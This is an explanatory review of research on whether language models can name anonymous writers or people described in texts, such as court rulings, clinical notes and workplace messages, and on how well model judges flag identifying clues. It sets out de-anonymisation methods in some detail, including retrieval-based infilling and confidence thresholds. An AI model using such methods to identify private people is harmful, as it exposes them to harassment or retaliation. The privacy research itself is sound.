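In Lee's test with three exam answers, the models' confidence had little relation to their accuracy. Confidence was a much better guide to accuracy here, at least for the Claude models. The figures below combine results from the stories, papers, Reddit comments and all 1,559 journal reviews.

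| Model | All answers correct | Average confidence | Share of answers with confidence of 25% or more | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 42.8% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

Ignoring all of Fable 5.2's answers below 25% confidence would give a precision of 87% and a recall of about 22%, and would keep four-fifths of its correct answers. Only 0.3% of all its answers, around nine, named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made such errors 17 times as often, and its confidence was almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

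As with the search-based methods, precision would be lower in a group with fewer identifiable writers. If such writers were ten times rarer and the number of wrong names stayed the same, precision would fall from 87% to about 39%. An employer trying to find out who in an ordinary workforce wrote an anonymous complaint would be closer to that situation.

Asking a model the same question several times is another, imperfect way to check its answer. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same answer every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were right and 94 were wrong.

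### Style, subject or a small field?

The content of a text can identify its writer even if the reader doesn't recognise the style. Reviewers often recommend their own papers, and a specialist's subject may leave only a few candidates. ICML 2020 had only 3,342 reviewers, so picking one takes under 12 bits of information, and recognising the subfield provides several of those bits.

Self-citation is the easiest of these clues to check. Among the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and for 17% of the reviews without a self-citation. Desai and colleagues could not make this comparison for ICML because it would have required new ethics approval, but self-citation is unlikely to explain most of the ICML result. Even if a quarter of the ICML reviews had contained a self-citation and the model had named all of those reviewers, it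 would still have correctly named about 40% of the rest.

To test the role of subject matter, the researchers told Opus 5.5 what 34 new papers were about and asked for two people who work on the problem. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus 5.5 named an author for 76%. In a specialised field, then, the topic alone is often enough to identify an author. The 23-point gain from the full text, or eight papers, need not come from style, because the full text also contains citations and technical choices that the abstract leaves out.

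Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 28% of the time from a journal review, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review. This means the model isn't just naming the obvious expert on the paper's topic. But a review also reveals its writer's expertise and opinions, so the model could still be relying on subject matter.

The models' explanations usually combine clues from content and style. For one signed review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 cited the writer's self-description as mainly a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view on whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. It named the right person with 27% confidence. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited the theme, clipped sentences without subjects, and others beginning with "For", and was 93% confident.

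Across 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned prior work or technical reasoning, and less often when it discussed the form of the review. This suggests that content matters a good deal for identifying academic writers, but the evidence is not conclusive because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answers.

Disguising the style while keeping the content is a more direct test. When another model rewrote the Reddit comments this way, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. Much of what it recognised therefore survived the change of wording. The study did not include the reverse test, in which people write in their usual style about something far from their usual subject. The nearest evidence comes from writers who tried this on themselves.

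### Journalists and bloggers test their own drafts

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from unpublished drafts, including work from high school and pieces in genres she had never published in. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) dates the test to April 2026 and notes that she had logged out and used incognito mode. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes her as saying that, given the 125-word opening of a political column, ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both prominent commentators. Piper points out that much of her writing is public and that the genre reduces the number of likely authors.

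Other writers soon tried the same thing. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, who found that Claude needed 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel to recognise her, but fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. Hanania reports in *Can AI Replace Me Already?* that Opus 4.7 named him after he pasted in about 500 unpublished words on the *Iliad*, a subject on which he had never published. These cases suggest that models can recognise some writers even outside their usual topics, although the writers' opinions and habits of argument may carry over along with their style.

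Chat apps can also reveal who is asking. In a LessWrong discussion, *claude knows who you are*, one participant found that a model could identify them from their saved custom instructions alone. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's coding tool included the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written, so they ran nearly all their authorship tests through a direct connection that carried no account details.

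In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself a very minor internet personality and reports that Claude reliably identified him after claiming to know nothing about him. His case conflicts with the familiarity results but does not refute them. In the imitation study, Opus 5.5 identified 197 Reddit accounts, including 31 it had rated as unfamiliar.

These tests are weak evidence of how often models succeed, because people whom a model fails to recognise have less reason to write about it, and nearly everyone who did write about it has published under their own name for years. That publishing history makes a large difference. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 named the writers of all 34 short stories by authors whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only three of the 71 stories by authors with no profile there.

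## Can models identify people whom a text describes, rather than its writer?

Models can identify a described person if the person is famous or if the models can find a document about the event described. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 named the right celebrity for 73% of descriptions that software had anonymised. But when researchers gave models 7,673 anonymised Swiss court rulings the same year, the models identified only one person. There is little evidence on everyday messages that mention a private person, which are probably the most common case.

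Methods that rely on writing style or posting history do not help identify a person whom someone else describes, because the text contains only the facts its writer chose to include, often about a single event. Those facts may be second-hand or wrong, and an investigator rarely has other posts to check them against.

### One phrase, three readers

Suppose someone asks in a hospital's workplace chat, "Is the nurse who was suspended after the March incident back yet?" Suppose also that hospitals nationwide suspended 300 nurses after incidents in March, and that this hospital suspended one.

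If a screenshot omits the hospital's name, a colleague on the same ward still recognizes the nurse immediately, but a stranger can't tell which of 300 nurses it describes.

Whether a model with web search can identify the nurse depends on what other people have published. If the hospital can be identified, perhaps from the chat's title, and the local newspaper named the nurse, one search may be enough. If the newspaper reported the suspension but withheld the name, the model can match the message to the nurse in the article but can't name them.

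| Reader | What the reader knows or can find | Nurses who fit | Can the reader name the nurse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Only the message | 300 | No |
| Colleague | The hospital and the suspended nurse | 1 | Yes |
| Model with web search | The hospital, but no report | 1 | No |
| Model with web search | The hospital and a report without a name | 1 | No |
| Model with web search | The hospital and a report with the name | 1 | Yes |
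| Model with web search | No hospital, and reports naming 6 of the 300 | 300 | Only by luck |

In the last row, a search finds six candidates, although 300 nurses fit the message. If all 300 are equally likely to be the one described, a model that picks one of the six has a one in 300 chance of being right. If newspapers had named only one of the 300, the match would look unique, but the model's chance of being right would still be one in 300.

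### Anonymised court rulings

Court rulings, like the hospital message, describe someone other than the writer, and the court removes that person's name before publication. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) report in *Anonymity at Risk?* that Switzerland registered at least 18 requests for name changes over about a decade after people re-identified convicts. They prompted language models to name the masked person in 7,673 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2019. Only the court knew the names, so it checked the plausible guesses. It confirmed only one person, whom two small models trained on legal texts had identified.

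This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The two successful models had 561 million parameters each, tiny by current standards. A larger model, mT0, treated the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and made no credible guesses. Nyffenegger and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only the 50 rulings where other models had made the most plausible guesses, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text. The researchers suspect that its privacy training held it back. It is also unclear how many people in the rulings could have been identified at all, since the press may never have written about most of them.

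A second test used seven rulings that the researchers had identified by hand, matching details such as the file number or the length of the sentence to newspaper articles. They collected about 100 articles for each ruling and added 1,000 unrelated ones. Different articles mentioned different facts about a person, and no single article was enough to identify them.

Without the newspaper articles, none of the models named anyone. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 summarise each ruling, used embeddings to find the five most similar newspaper passages, and gave the summary and passages to a model. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, although each model gave a full name only once. Both missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

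The rulings were the same in both conditions, so access to the articles must have made the difference. But the researchers had collected many of the articles by searching for the person's name, which an outsider would not have. With only seven cases, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 96%.

*Generative AI Models* (2024), a report on risks for industry and public authorities, similarly argues that re-identification from rulings is especially plausible if the model's training data included news articles about the person that mention the same places. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cites the Swiss study as evidence of low risk for well-anonymised rulings. No one appears to have repeated the test with current models, so this evidence reflects only what models could do in 2023.

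### Famous people are much easier

GPT-4 did far better on Wikipedia pages. Nyffenegger and colleagues masked the person's name in 10,000 biographies, gave models the first 1,000 characters and allowed five guesses. GPT-4 got at least part of the name right for 71% of the people, though "Max Orwell" would count as a partial match for George Orwell. The study's combined score implies that it got the surname right for about 62%. The masked pages still included dates, places and job titles, and the researchers had chosen long articles because these tend to be about prominent people.

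Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022) found in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* that removing those other details still leaves many clues to a person's identity. They trained models to match the opening text of a Wikipedia biography to the right "infobox", the panel of facts beside the article, from among those of 728,321 people. They counted a match if any model in a small group ranked the right infobox first.

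| What the researchers removed | Keyword search | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 99.6% |
| All named entities, such as people, places and organisations | 4.3% | 79.7% |
| Every word that also appeared in the infobox | 0.0% | 31.9% |

Keyword search needs shared words, but the trained models had learned which descriptions tend to go with which facts. For example, a text about someone who "kept goal" could match an infobox that lists a football position. People who tried the task found it nearly impossible to identify who was described, even when the text was only lightly masked. However, the models had a great advantage because the pool always contained a detailed record of the right person.

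Ordinary people's descriptions of others are also less uniform than Wikipedia articles, which follow a standard form. In *Textwash*, Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022) had 401 people each describe a celebrity, a "semifamous" person with a Wikipedia page, and an invented person. Their anonymisation software, also called Textwash, replaced names, places, dates, occupations and other revealing details with labels. Another 366 people then tried to identify the people described.

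| Person described | Descriptions identified |
|---|---|
| Celebrity | 18.25% |
| Semifamous | 2.01% |
| Invented | 1.01% |

Readers could identify an invented person only if the software missed the name, so the 1% result shows roughly how often that happened. The result for semifamous people is too close to 1% to show that readers recognised anyone from the facts. Having a Wikipedia page did not make someone easy to identify if readers had never heard of them.

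The choice of details mattered even for celebrities. Every reader recognised the singer Ed Sheeran from a description that mentioned his ginger hair and the title of one of his hits, but none recognised him from another that mentioned his birthplace, his acting and his rank among the richest musicians.

In *Man vs the machine*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) gave GPT-3.5 1,080 anonymised descriptions of 20 celebrities from a second Textwash experiment. The model named the right person for 72.6% of them, compared with 26.4% for human readers. Allowing a second guess raised its score to 79.7%. When it was wrong, it often named someone similar, such as Meryl Streep instead of Judi Dench. It also repeatedly confused J.K. Rowling with Sam Smith, which led the researchers to discover that eight of the descriptions were labelled with the wrong name.

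The comparison with human readers probably exaggerates the model's advantage. GPT-3.5's prompt described the person as a celebrity, which ruled out nearly everyone. In their first experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues averaged the readers' answers to each description, so a description that only one of three readers got right would usually not have counted as identified. If they did the same in the second experiment, the 26.4% figure understates how often at least one reader identified the person.

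Patsakis and Lykousas chose celebrities because GPT-3.5's training data very likely included text about them. They did not test the model on semifamous people, so their result doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as people become less well known. Desai and colleagues found that it falls steeply for writers, and the same may well be true of people whom others describe.

### Filling in a masked document

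Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured how much the available background texts matter. Their method tries to restore the masked words in a document. A keyword search first picks 100 related texts from a collection. A second search finds the passages most likely to help with one gap, and a language model uses them to fill it. The method repeats the last two steps until no gaps remain.

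They tested it on 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights and 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients. The table shows the share of gaps that a small model filled with exactly the original words.

| Background texts | Biographies | Rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| General | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| General, plus the originals of other documents | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
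| All of these, plus the original of the same document | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method can recover up to 80% of the masked passages. That requires the collection to include the unmasked original, so the method only has to find and copy the answer. Results for the clinical notes also improved a great deal in the third row, probably because most patients had several notes and details masked in one appeared in others.

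With general background texts, the small model restored 12% of the indirect identifiers in the rulings exactly, and a larger model, Mistral, scored about 48% on a measure that gives partial credit. These results do not support Charpentier and Lison's conclusion that even modest background knowledge is enough to recover most indirect identifiers. The researchers had even added a machine-written news article, blog post and court report about every case, which is more coverage than most real cases receive.

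Filling the gaps using general background texts also did little to reveal whom a ruling was about. A separate program ranked the 127 possible names and put the right one in its top ten for 28.3% of the masked rulings, compared with about 8% by chance. Filling the gaps raised that share to only 31.5% with general background texts, but to 61.4% when the original ruling was included. For the clinical notes, the right patient out of 85 was in the top ten 57.0% of the time even with the gaps unfilled. The researchers warn that the synthetic notes may contain patterns that made the patients easier to identify.

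Finding useful background texts is hard partly because search tools rely on names. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), which combines a similar method with newer reasoning models, reports that ready-made retrieval models perform poorly on masked documents for this reason. The paper instead trains a retrieval model on masked Wikipedia biographies.

### Real hospital notes

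Clinical notes are a better test of identifying private people, because patients usually have no public profile. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used three anonymisation tools to mask notes about heart-failure patients at a New York hospital, then trained a model to match each note to the right patient record. After the best tool had masked everything it recognised as identifying, the model still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

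The researchers trained the model on the hospital's own notes and records, which included birth dates and addresses, so the result applies only to someone inside the hospital or someone who has stolen its database. They also picked notes with many identifying details. When they used the first note in each patient's file, accuracy during development was only 5%. Choosing more revealing notes and letting the model read more of each one raised it to 90% before masking. The 9% is therefore probably too high for a typical note, but the result shows that a private person can be identifiable to a reader who holds the right records.

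### Current models working from facts alone

The synthetic interviews in Wen and Li's AgentDoxx test provide more recent evidence, even though the interviewees speak in the first person. A model wrote the answers, so they contain none of the real people's writing style. Anyone who identified those people had to rely on the facts, as a reader of a description would.

Without web search, three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the interviewees, compared with 48% for the best configurations with search. GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. Wen and Li also reran, without search, the interviews in which two of the models had used search to identify the interviewee. The results depended on how each model had first identified the person.

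| How the model had used the name when it could search | Kimi K3 still correct without search | GLM-5.3 Flash still correct without search |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for it before seeing it in earlier results | 81% | 80% |
| Searched for it only after seeing it in earlier results | 25% | 18% |

The models could evidently identify many people in the first group from training data alone, but needed web search for most of the second. Removing web search would therefore protect someone like the nurse if the only report of the suspension was a recent article in a local paper. It would give much less protection to someone the model could identify without searching.

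Models have improved quickly since the Swiss study. On 143 of the interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) used search to name 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The gap overstates the progress over that period because GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model. Neither figure is a typical success rate, since the sample includes only interviews that at least one model had solved. Still, given these results, a near-zero score from 2023 is a poor guide to what a model could do with the Swiss rulings today.

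These interviews also reveal far more than a passing mention does. They contain about 800 words of answers on average and are based on people with a public profile. The message about the nurse has only one sentence, and the nurse may not have a public profile.

### Private people and the missing answer key

None of these studies measures how often a model can name a private person from a brief mention in an everyday message. The Swiss rulings describe private people, but at much greater length, and cases that reach a supreme court are more likely than most to appear in the news. The hospital study covers private patients, but its model had their records. Neither the 73% for celebrities nor the single success in 7,673 rulings should be taken as an estimate for workplace chats.

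One reason for the gap is that researchers need to know the right name to score an answer. Often only the court or hospital that removed the name has it, and privacy duties limit what it can share. The Swiss court agreed to only limited checking of guesses. Researchers can try to identify people themselves, but with the Swiss rulings this took so much work that they ended up with only seven. Identifying people also exposes those who never agreed to take part. An employee who donates chat messages to a study can't consent on behalf of the nurse.

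Testing models on invented people avoids the consent problem, but no newspaper has written about them, so these tests cannot show what a model would find by searching. Public figures have known names and plenty of coverage, which most private people lack. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of health research, also describes the risk that remains after anonymisation as hard to quantify.

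Researchers also cannot reliably count false accusations unless they know the right name. If a model is asked about the nurse and names someone whom another hospital suspended in March, that name fits the whole message. Only a person who knows who the nurse is could tell that it is wrong.

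## How reliably can a model flag a description that identifies someone?

A program can warn that the message may identify the suspended nurse even if it does not know who the nurse is. Ordinary privacy software would probably let the message through, because it looks for names and numbers. A *model judge* is a language model asked to decide whether a text contains a reference that identifies a person. In a 2026 test on clues that reveal a personal attribute only in combination, the best model scored 75 out of 100 and ordinary privacy tools scored zero. But the messages were synthetic, the models were told what to look for, and the test covered only facts about the sender, so it does not show how often a model judge would catch a description of someone else.

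### Why standard tools miss descriptions

Pattern matching searches for text with a fixed form, such as an email address or a phone number. *Named-entity recognition* uses a trained program to label the names of people, places and organisations, and often dates. In the message about the nurse, such a program might mark "March", but it would probably not mark "the nurse who was suspended", because those are all ordinary words.

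*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports an independent test of OpenAI's detector of the same name, which covers eight categories, on 32 datasets. The detector caught email addresses most reliably, followed by phone numbers, account numbers, postal addresses and people's names. It was less reliable on identifiers with less regular forms, and a descriptive reference has no regular form. OpenAI (2026) expects the detector to be most useful as part of a larger privacy system. Another recent detector, described in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), covers 12 categories of structured identifier.

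Court judgments contain a much wider range of clues. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) had twelve law students annotate 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case came with the name of one person to protect. The students decided which phrases to mask so that a motivated stranger could not identify that person using public information. Of 155,006 phrases, they classed 4.4% as direct identifiers and 63.4% as indirect identifiers, and left the rest unmasked.

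The researchers then compared the students' choices with those of three programs: a general named-entity recogniser; Presidio, Microsoft's open-source privacy tool; and Longformer, a small language model that they trained on part of the annotated cases.

| Program | Direct identifiers found | Indirect identifiers found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General recogniser | 94.0% | 87.4% | 44.1% |
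| Presidio | 46.0% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| Presidio, also masking organisations | 46.3% | 80.2% | 54.2% |
| Longformer, trained on the cases | 100% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

An identifier counts as found only if the program masks every mention of it, since any unmasked mention still reveals it. Precision is the share of masked words that the students had also masked. Presidio missed all the case numbers, which directly identify the person, because its developers had not trained it to look for them. The general recogniser caught them only because it masked long numbers of any kind.

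The recogniser could reach 87.4% and still miss many descriptions, because dates make up 49% of the indirect identifiers in these cases, and names of people, organisations and places account for most of the rest. The two categories that contain most descriptive phrases, demographic details (including job titles) and miscellaneous facts, make up only 8%, so a program could miss every phrase in both and still find 92% of the marked mentions. Even Longformer missed these two categories, along with organisations, far more often than the others. It made an error on "deputy director in charge of credit cards", a phrase that could single out a bank employee and may be the only clue in a one-line chat message.

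### Asking a judge to mark the clues

A model can mark the phrases that identify someone, rate the text as a whole, or try to identify the person and flag the text if it succeeds. Marking phrases is the most useful to a writer because it shows what to change.

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests how well a judge marks revealing clues in 5,000 synthetic messages. In one example, a guest writes to an accommodation provider and mentions a fridge that stays cold, a list of carbohydrate grams and a juice box by the bed. Each detail could have many explanations, but together they suggest diabetes. The judge receives the message, the sender's true profile and a list of the attributes the sender wants to hide. It must return every clue in each revealing group and name the attribute revealed.

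To build the messages, the researchers first had a language model infer the attribute from each clue alone and then from the group. They measured how far the clues moved the model from chance towards certainty:

lift = (confidence − chance) / (1 − chance)

A clue counted as weak if its lift was below 0.45, and a group of clues counted as revealing if its lift was at least 0.50. For gender, which has two options in the test, a weak clue can raise the model's confidence to just under 72.5%, and a group counts as revealing at 75%. Some groups may therefore be little more revealing than their strongest clue.

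A model that finds only some of the clues in a group gets partial credit equal to the square of the share it found. Finding two clues out of three earns 4/9, or 44%. The overall score combines precision and recall, both of which include this partial credit.

| Judge | Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.4 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.8 | 85.3 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 64.3 |
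| Gemma 4 12B, the best model small enough for a home computer | 24.2 | 20.6 | 29.3 |
| Human reviewers without help, on 200 messages | 23.0 | 34.8 | 17.1 |
| Best existing privacy detector, with a model to group its results | 6.2 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Presidio | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's Privacy Filter also scored zero. The test assumes that a standard tool has already removed explicit identifiers, so a zero means that these tools do nothing about the remaining clues, not that they fail to remove explicit identifiers.

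The low human score is striking because the reviewers had helped create the benchmark and knew what kind of clue to expect. It is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that people are only slightly better than chance at recognising what a model can infer. The reviewers' score rose to 53.7 after they saw Claude Opus 5's suggestions, but Claude alone scored 60.1 on the same messages. The reviewers mostly accepted its suggestions and seldom found a group that it had missed. A human check would therefore do little to reduce a judge's misses.

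Using the best models reduces the sender's privacy, because they run on a company's servers and the sender must send the company both the message and a personal profile to be checked. Training a small model offers a way to avoid this. One with four billion parameters improved from 7.7 to 79.8 after training on 3,500 of the messages, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6 on the same test set. But the same process generated the training and test messages, so the small model may have learned patterns specific to that process, and its advantage could shrink on real messages.

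Independent evidence from medical records gives some support for training. In *Beyond De-Identification* (2025), a trained tagger marked indirect identifiers in hospital discharge summaries better than prompted language models did. Giving the language models examples sometimes made them perform worse.

The synthetic data limits what the scores can show. The researchers built the messages with leading commercial models and tested models from the same families, so the clues may suit those models especially well. The researchers also looked for similar groups in 700 documents written by people, but only 20 passed their quality check. Few of the documents came with reliable facts about their authors, so the low count suggests that verifiable examples are hard to collect, not that people rarely leave such clues.

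### Rating the whole text

Asking a model for a single rating is simpler and needs no annotated phrases. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, had 13 language models rate 250 texts from 1 ("harmless") to 5 ("extremely private"). The texts came from sources such as emails, reviews and mental-health forums. They also had 677 people rate 20 of the texts each on the same scale, so every text received about 55 human ratings.

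They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The people reached only 0.39. The 13 models reached 0.58 among themselves, but the figure was 0.84 for the seven commercial models and 0.13 for the two smallest open ones.

Most models agreed closely with the average human rating of a text but much less with individual people, partly because averaging 55 ratings per text cancels out individual quirks. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models may be more objective than people at this task. Agreement between models is weak evidence for that, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

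A bigger problem for finding identifying descriptions is that the scale combines sensitivity with identifiability. One text in the survey, from someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feels like a burden on their husband, is deeply personal, but thousands of people could have written it. The question about the suspended nurse sounds routine but points to one person. A judge that rates the first text 4 and the second 2 may match human opinion perfectly and still fail to flag the one that identifies someone.

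The models also gave higher ratings than people did, choosing 3 and 4 more often and 1 and 2 less often. But model judges can also under-warn. *CI-Work* (2026) used one to decide whether workplace AI agents had used particular pieces of context in their output. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators in 88% of cases, and 38 of its 43 errors were missed uses of the information. The tasks differ, so a judge's tendency to over-warn or under-warn has to be measured on the task it will do.

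### Estimating how many people fit

A rating is clearer if it estimates the size of the anonymity set, which is the number of people who fit what a text reveals about its writer. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) developed a method called BRANCH that estimates this number, *k*.

In BRANCH, a language model first arranges the disclosed attributes in a convenient order and identifies which ones depend on each other. It then uses those dependencies to estimate the share of people with each attribute, and a program multiplies the population by these shares, much like the earlier calculation for the hospital pharmacist. Without BRANCH, models sometimes treated related attributes as independent. For a writer who mentions both autism and social anxiety, OpenAI's o3-mini used a general rate of 10% for social anxiety, although the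 researchers put the rate among autistic people at 50%.

Two annotators used public statistics to work out reference values for *k*, the number of people who fit a description, in Reddit posts and chatbot conversations. To check their approach, they also estimated the sizes of 100 groups with known populations and were off by an average of 22%. The estimates from o3-mini were within a factor of five of the reference value 72.6% of the time with BRANCH, and 59.1% of the time when it reasoned step by step without BRANCH. In about 12% of cases, BRANCH put *k* more than five times too high, which would falsely reassure the writer. Without BRANCH, that happened in 28% of cases, including one where o3-mini estimated that 2.5 million people fitted a post that described only one person.

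A factor of five is a wide margin for a safety check, since an estimate of 20 counts as correct if the true number is anywhere from 4 to 100. A judge meant to catch texts that fit fewer than five people should flag every estimate up to 20, and it would still miss cases with larger errors. Repeating the estimate helps to find those cases. When Zheng and colleagues ran BRANCH with GPT-4o five times on each Reddit post, the average was within a factor of five for 86% of posts with fairly consistent estimates, but for only 49% of the others.

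The test gave the models a list of the disclosures that people had found in each text, so it measured only the counting. A judge that also had to find the disclosures would overestimate *k* whenever it missed one. Events are also hard to count. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), which applies BRANCH to chatbot prompts, explains that the method selects disclosures that population statistics can plausibly cover. Statistics exist for nurses in a city, but not for nurses suspended after the incident in March. If the method left out the suspension, it would count every nurse at the hospital and miss the detail that identifies one of them.

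Zheng and colleagues caution that even a correct estimate of *k* = 1 means only that someone who already knew the relevant facts, such as a friend, could identify the writer.

### Attempting the inference

A judge can try to infer the details itself instead of predicting what a reader could infer. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) used such attempts to test anonymisation software. They drew attributes from US census survey records, choosing people who had a more than 90% chance of being singled out by five facts, such as state, birth date and occupation. GPT-4.1 then used each person's facts to write a transcript of, for example, a medical appointment or a work meeting.

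GPT-4.1 also made the re-identification attempts. A person counted as re-identified if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number. Otherwise, a statistical model calculated the chance of picking the right American based on the attributes GPT-4.1 had inferred correctly. A chance above 20%, meaning that fewer than five people fit, also counted as re-identification.

The attempt succeeded on every unedited transcript that stated the facts plainly, including one direct identifier each. It succeeded for 32% of people when the unedited transcripts only implied the indirect identifiers. A judge that treated a failed attempt as proof of safety would have marked the other 68% as safe, although the facts behind each text were enough to identify someone. Some of those texts may have been safe because GPT-4.1 wrote the clues too faintly for any reader. The test cannot distinguish them from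 texts in which a stronger model or a well-informed colleague would have identified the person.

An attempt can also fail because the model refuses to guess. Krčo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 partly because the newer GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes. GPT-4 may have withheld guesses for similar reasons in the Swiss court study. A judge that counted refusals as failed inferences would pass more texts if its model refused more often.

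The attempt covers only the attributes the prompt asks about. Krčo and colleagues also used repeated attempts to guide a text-editing program. With the full list of 15 identifiers, 2% of people remained identifiable from plainly stated facts, compared with 44% with a random five from the list.

A judge checking the message about the nurse would have no answer key to confirm a name. If the name was right, the judge would have identified the person it was meant to protect. Attempts that involve web searches are also expensive. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars per person, so checking 10,000 messages at that rate would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

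### Can a model that infers an attribute also flag it?

Results from *QuasiLeak-Bench* suggest that a model can often draw an inference once someone has pointed to the evidence, but overlook the same evidence when reading the whole message. When researchers showed the chosen clues to models from four families that had not originally verified them, the models accepted more than 80% of the evidence. When five commercial models had to find the clues in full messages, their recall ranged from 46% to 77%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the recall includes partial credit and the models differ.

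The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. Adding worked examples raised Claude Opus 5's score from 45.0 to 67.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 64.7 to 75.4. Much of the improvement probably came from showing the models more clearly what to report, since the examples did not give them new knowledge about diabetes or income.

All these tests explicitly prompted the model to look for private information. They do not measure whether a chatbot asked to correct the grammar of the message about the nurse would also mention that the message might identify someone. The large effect of a few examples is a reason to doubt that models would do this consistently, but this evidence is indirect. A direct test would give the same model the same messages with three different requests: infer the attribute, check for identifying clues, and carry out an unrelated task. Comparing the results would show how often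 a model warns about attributes it can infer.

### 10,000 messages and 925 warnings

A model judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls when identifying descriptions are rare, just as a search method's precision falls when few people have a match. Suppose, using invented rates, that 500 of 10,000 workplace messages contain an identifying description, and that the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 450 messages correctly and 475 wrongly, for a precision of about 49%.

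| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying description | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No identifying description | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Precision is 450/925, or 49%, so slightly more than half the warnings are false. If only 100 of the messages contained an identifying description, the same judge would give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, for a precision of 15%.

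A stricter judge that caught 70% of the 500 descriptions and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would give 350 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Its precision would be 79%, but it would miss 150 descriptions instead of 50. Which judge is better depends on what happens after a warning. If the writer sees a note before sending, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, although people may start to ignore the notes if half of them are wrong. If the message goes to a human reviewer, every false alarm shows a private message to another person.

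These calculations assume that everyone agrees on which messages identify someone. In the court cases, two annotators agreed on both a phrase's boundaries and its label (direct identifier, indirect identifier or no need to mask) only 67% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pilán and colleagues point out that masking different combinations of clues can protect the same person, so some disagreements are not mistakes. Likewise, some of a model's apparent false alarms would be warnings that another careful reader would also have given.

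A second judge could recheck the 925 flagged messages. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm 405 of the correct warnings and only about 24 of the false ones. But a second copy of the same model would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

### The privacy check in Anthropic's Clio

Anthropic uses a model to judge privacy in Clio, a system that analyses how people use its Claude chatbot. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the steps. A model extracts short descriptions from each conversation and is instructed to leave out identifying information. The system groups similar conversations and removes groups with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats. A model then summarises each remaining group, and another model, the auditor, rates the summary's privacy from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains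 only general details).

The auditor's task is easier than judging workplace messages, because the auditor reads summaries of many conversations. A summary of 50 chats about hospital work would probably leave out the suspended nurse. But if dozens of colleagues had asked Claude about the same suspension, the summary could still describe the nurse, since the minimum group size would then offer no protection.

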